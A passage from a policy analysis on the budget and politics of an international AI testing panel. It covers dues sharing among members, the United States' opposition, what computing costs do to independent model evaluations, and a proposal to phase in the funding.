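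The other members could afford to replace the American share. If they split the full $80 million in dues, each would pay 28% more. Japan's dues would rise from $5.5 million to $7.1 million, and China's from $16 million to $20.5 million. But China would then pay more than a quarter of the total, which could give it more influence and make Washington even more hostile. Keeping the 22% cap would limit China's share, but the remaining members would together have to pay about $3 million more.

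The Panel went ahead despite American opposition in the vote. The United States objected specifically to the UN's authority. In 2024, under the previous administration, it hosted the first meeting of the network of national institutes, and it still pays for its own testing centre. An arrangement that leaves each government in charge of its own tests is more likely to include the United States than one with a common budget.

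### When is money the obstacle?

Cost is often the obstacle to independent testing of models already on sale. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent and universities in the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong, could test OpenAI's best public model as ordinary customers, but they limited each task to three hours because of the cost. Hugging Face reports that AI safety institutes trying to evaluate advanced agents now reach the limits of their budgets before the limits of their technical skill. A computing budget of $20 million would make a large difference to such work.

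Funding helps much less with testing a model that its developer has not released, because the developer must first agree to give testers access or be compelled to by law. However large its budget, a body without that access can test the model only after the public has it, and usually only with the developer's safeguards switched on, which may hide what the model could do without them.

Political will becomes the obstacle once a test finds something dangerous. The governments able to delay the release or restrict the model are the ones with the most to lose from doing so. Curl asks why a state worried about its position in AI would defer to an international body when it and a few allies can write their own standards and export controls. More staff would make the body's warnings better founded but would not give such a state a reason to act on them.

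This suggests raising the money in stages. A body that tested only released models would not need the secure sites and could do the core work for about $53 million a year. Its founders could ask for the rest once a developer or a law gave its testers access to unreleased models.
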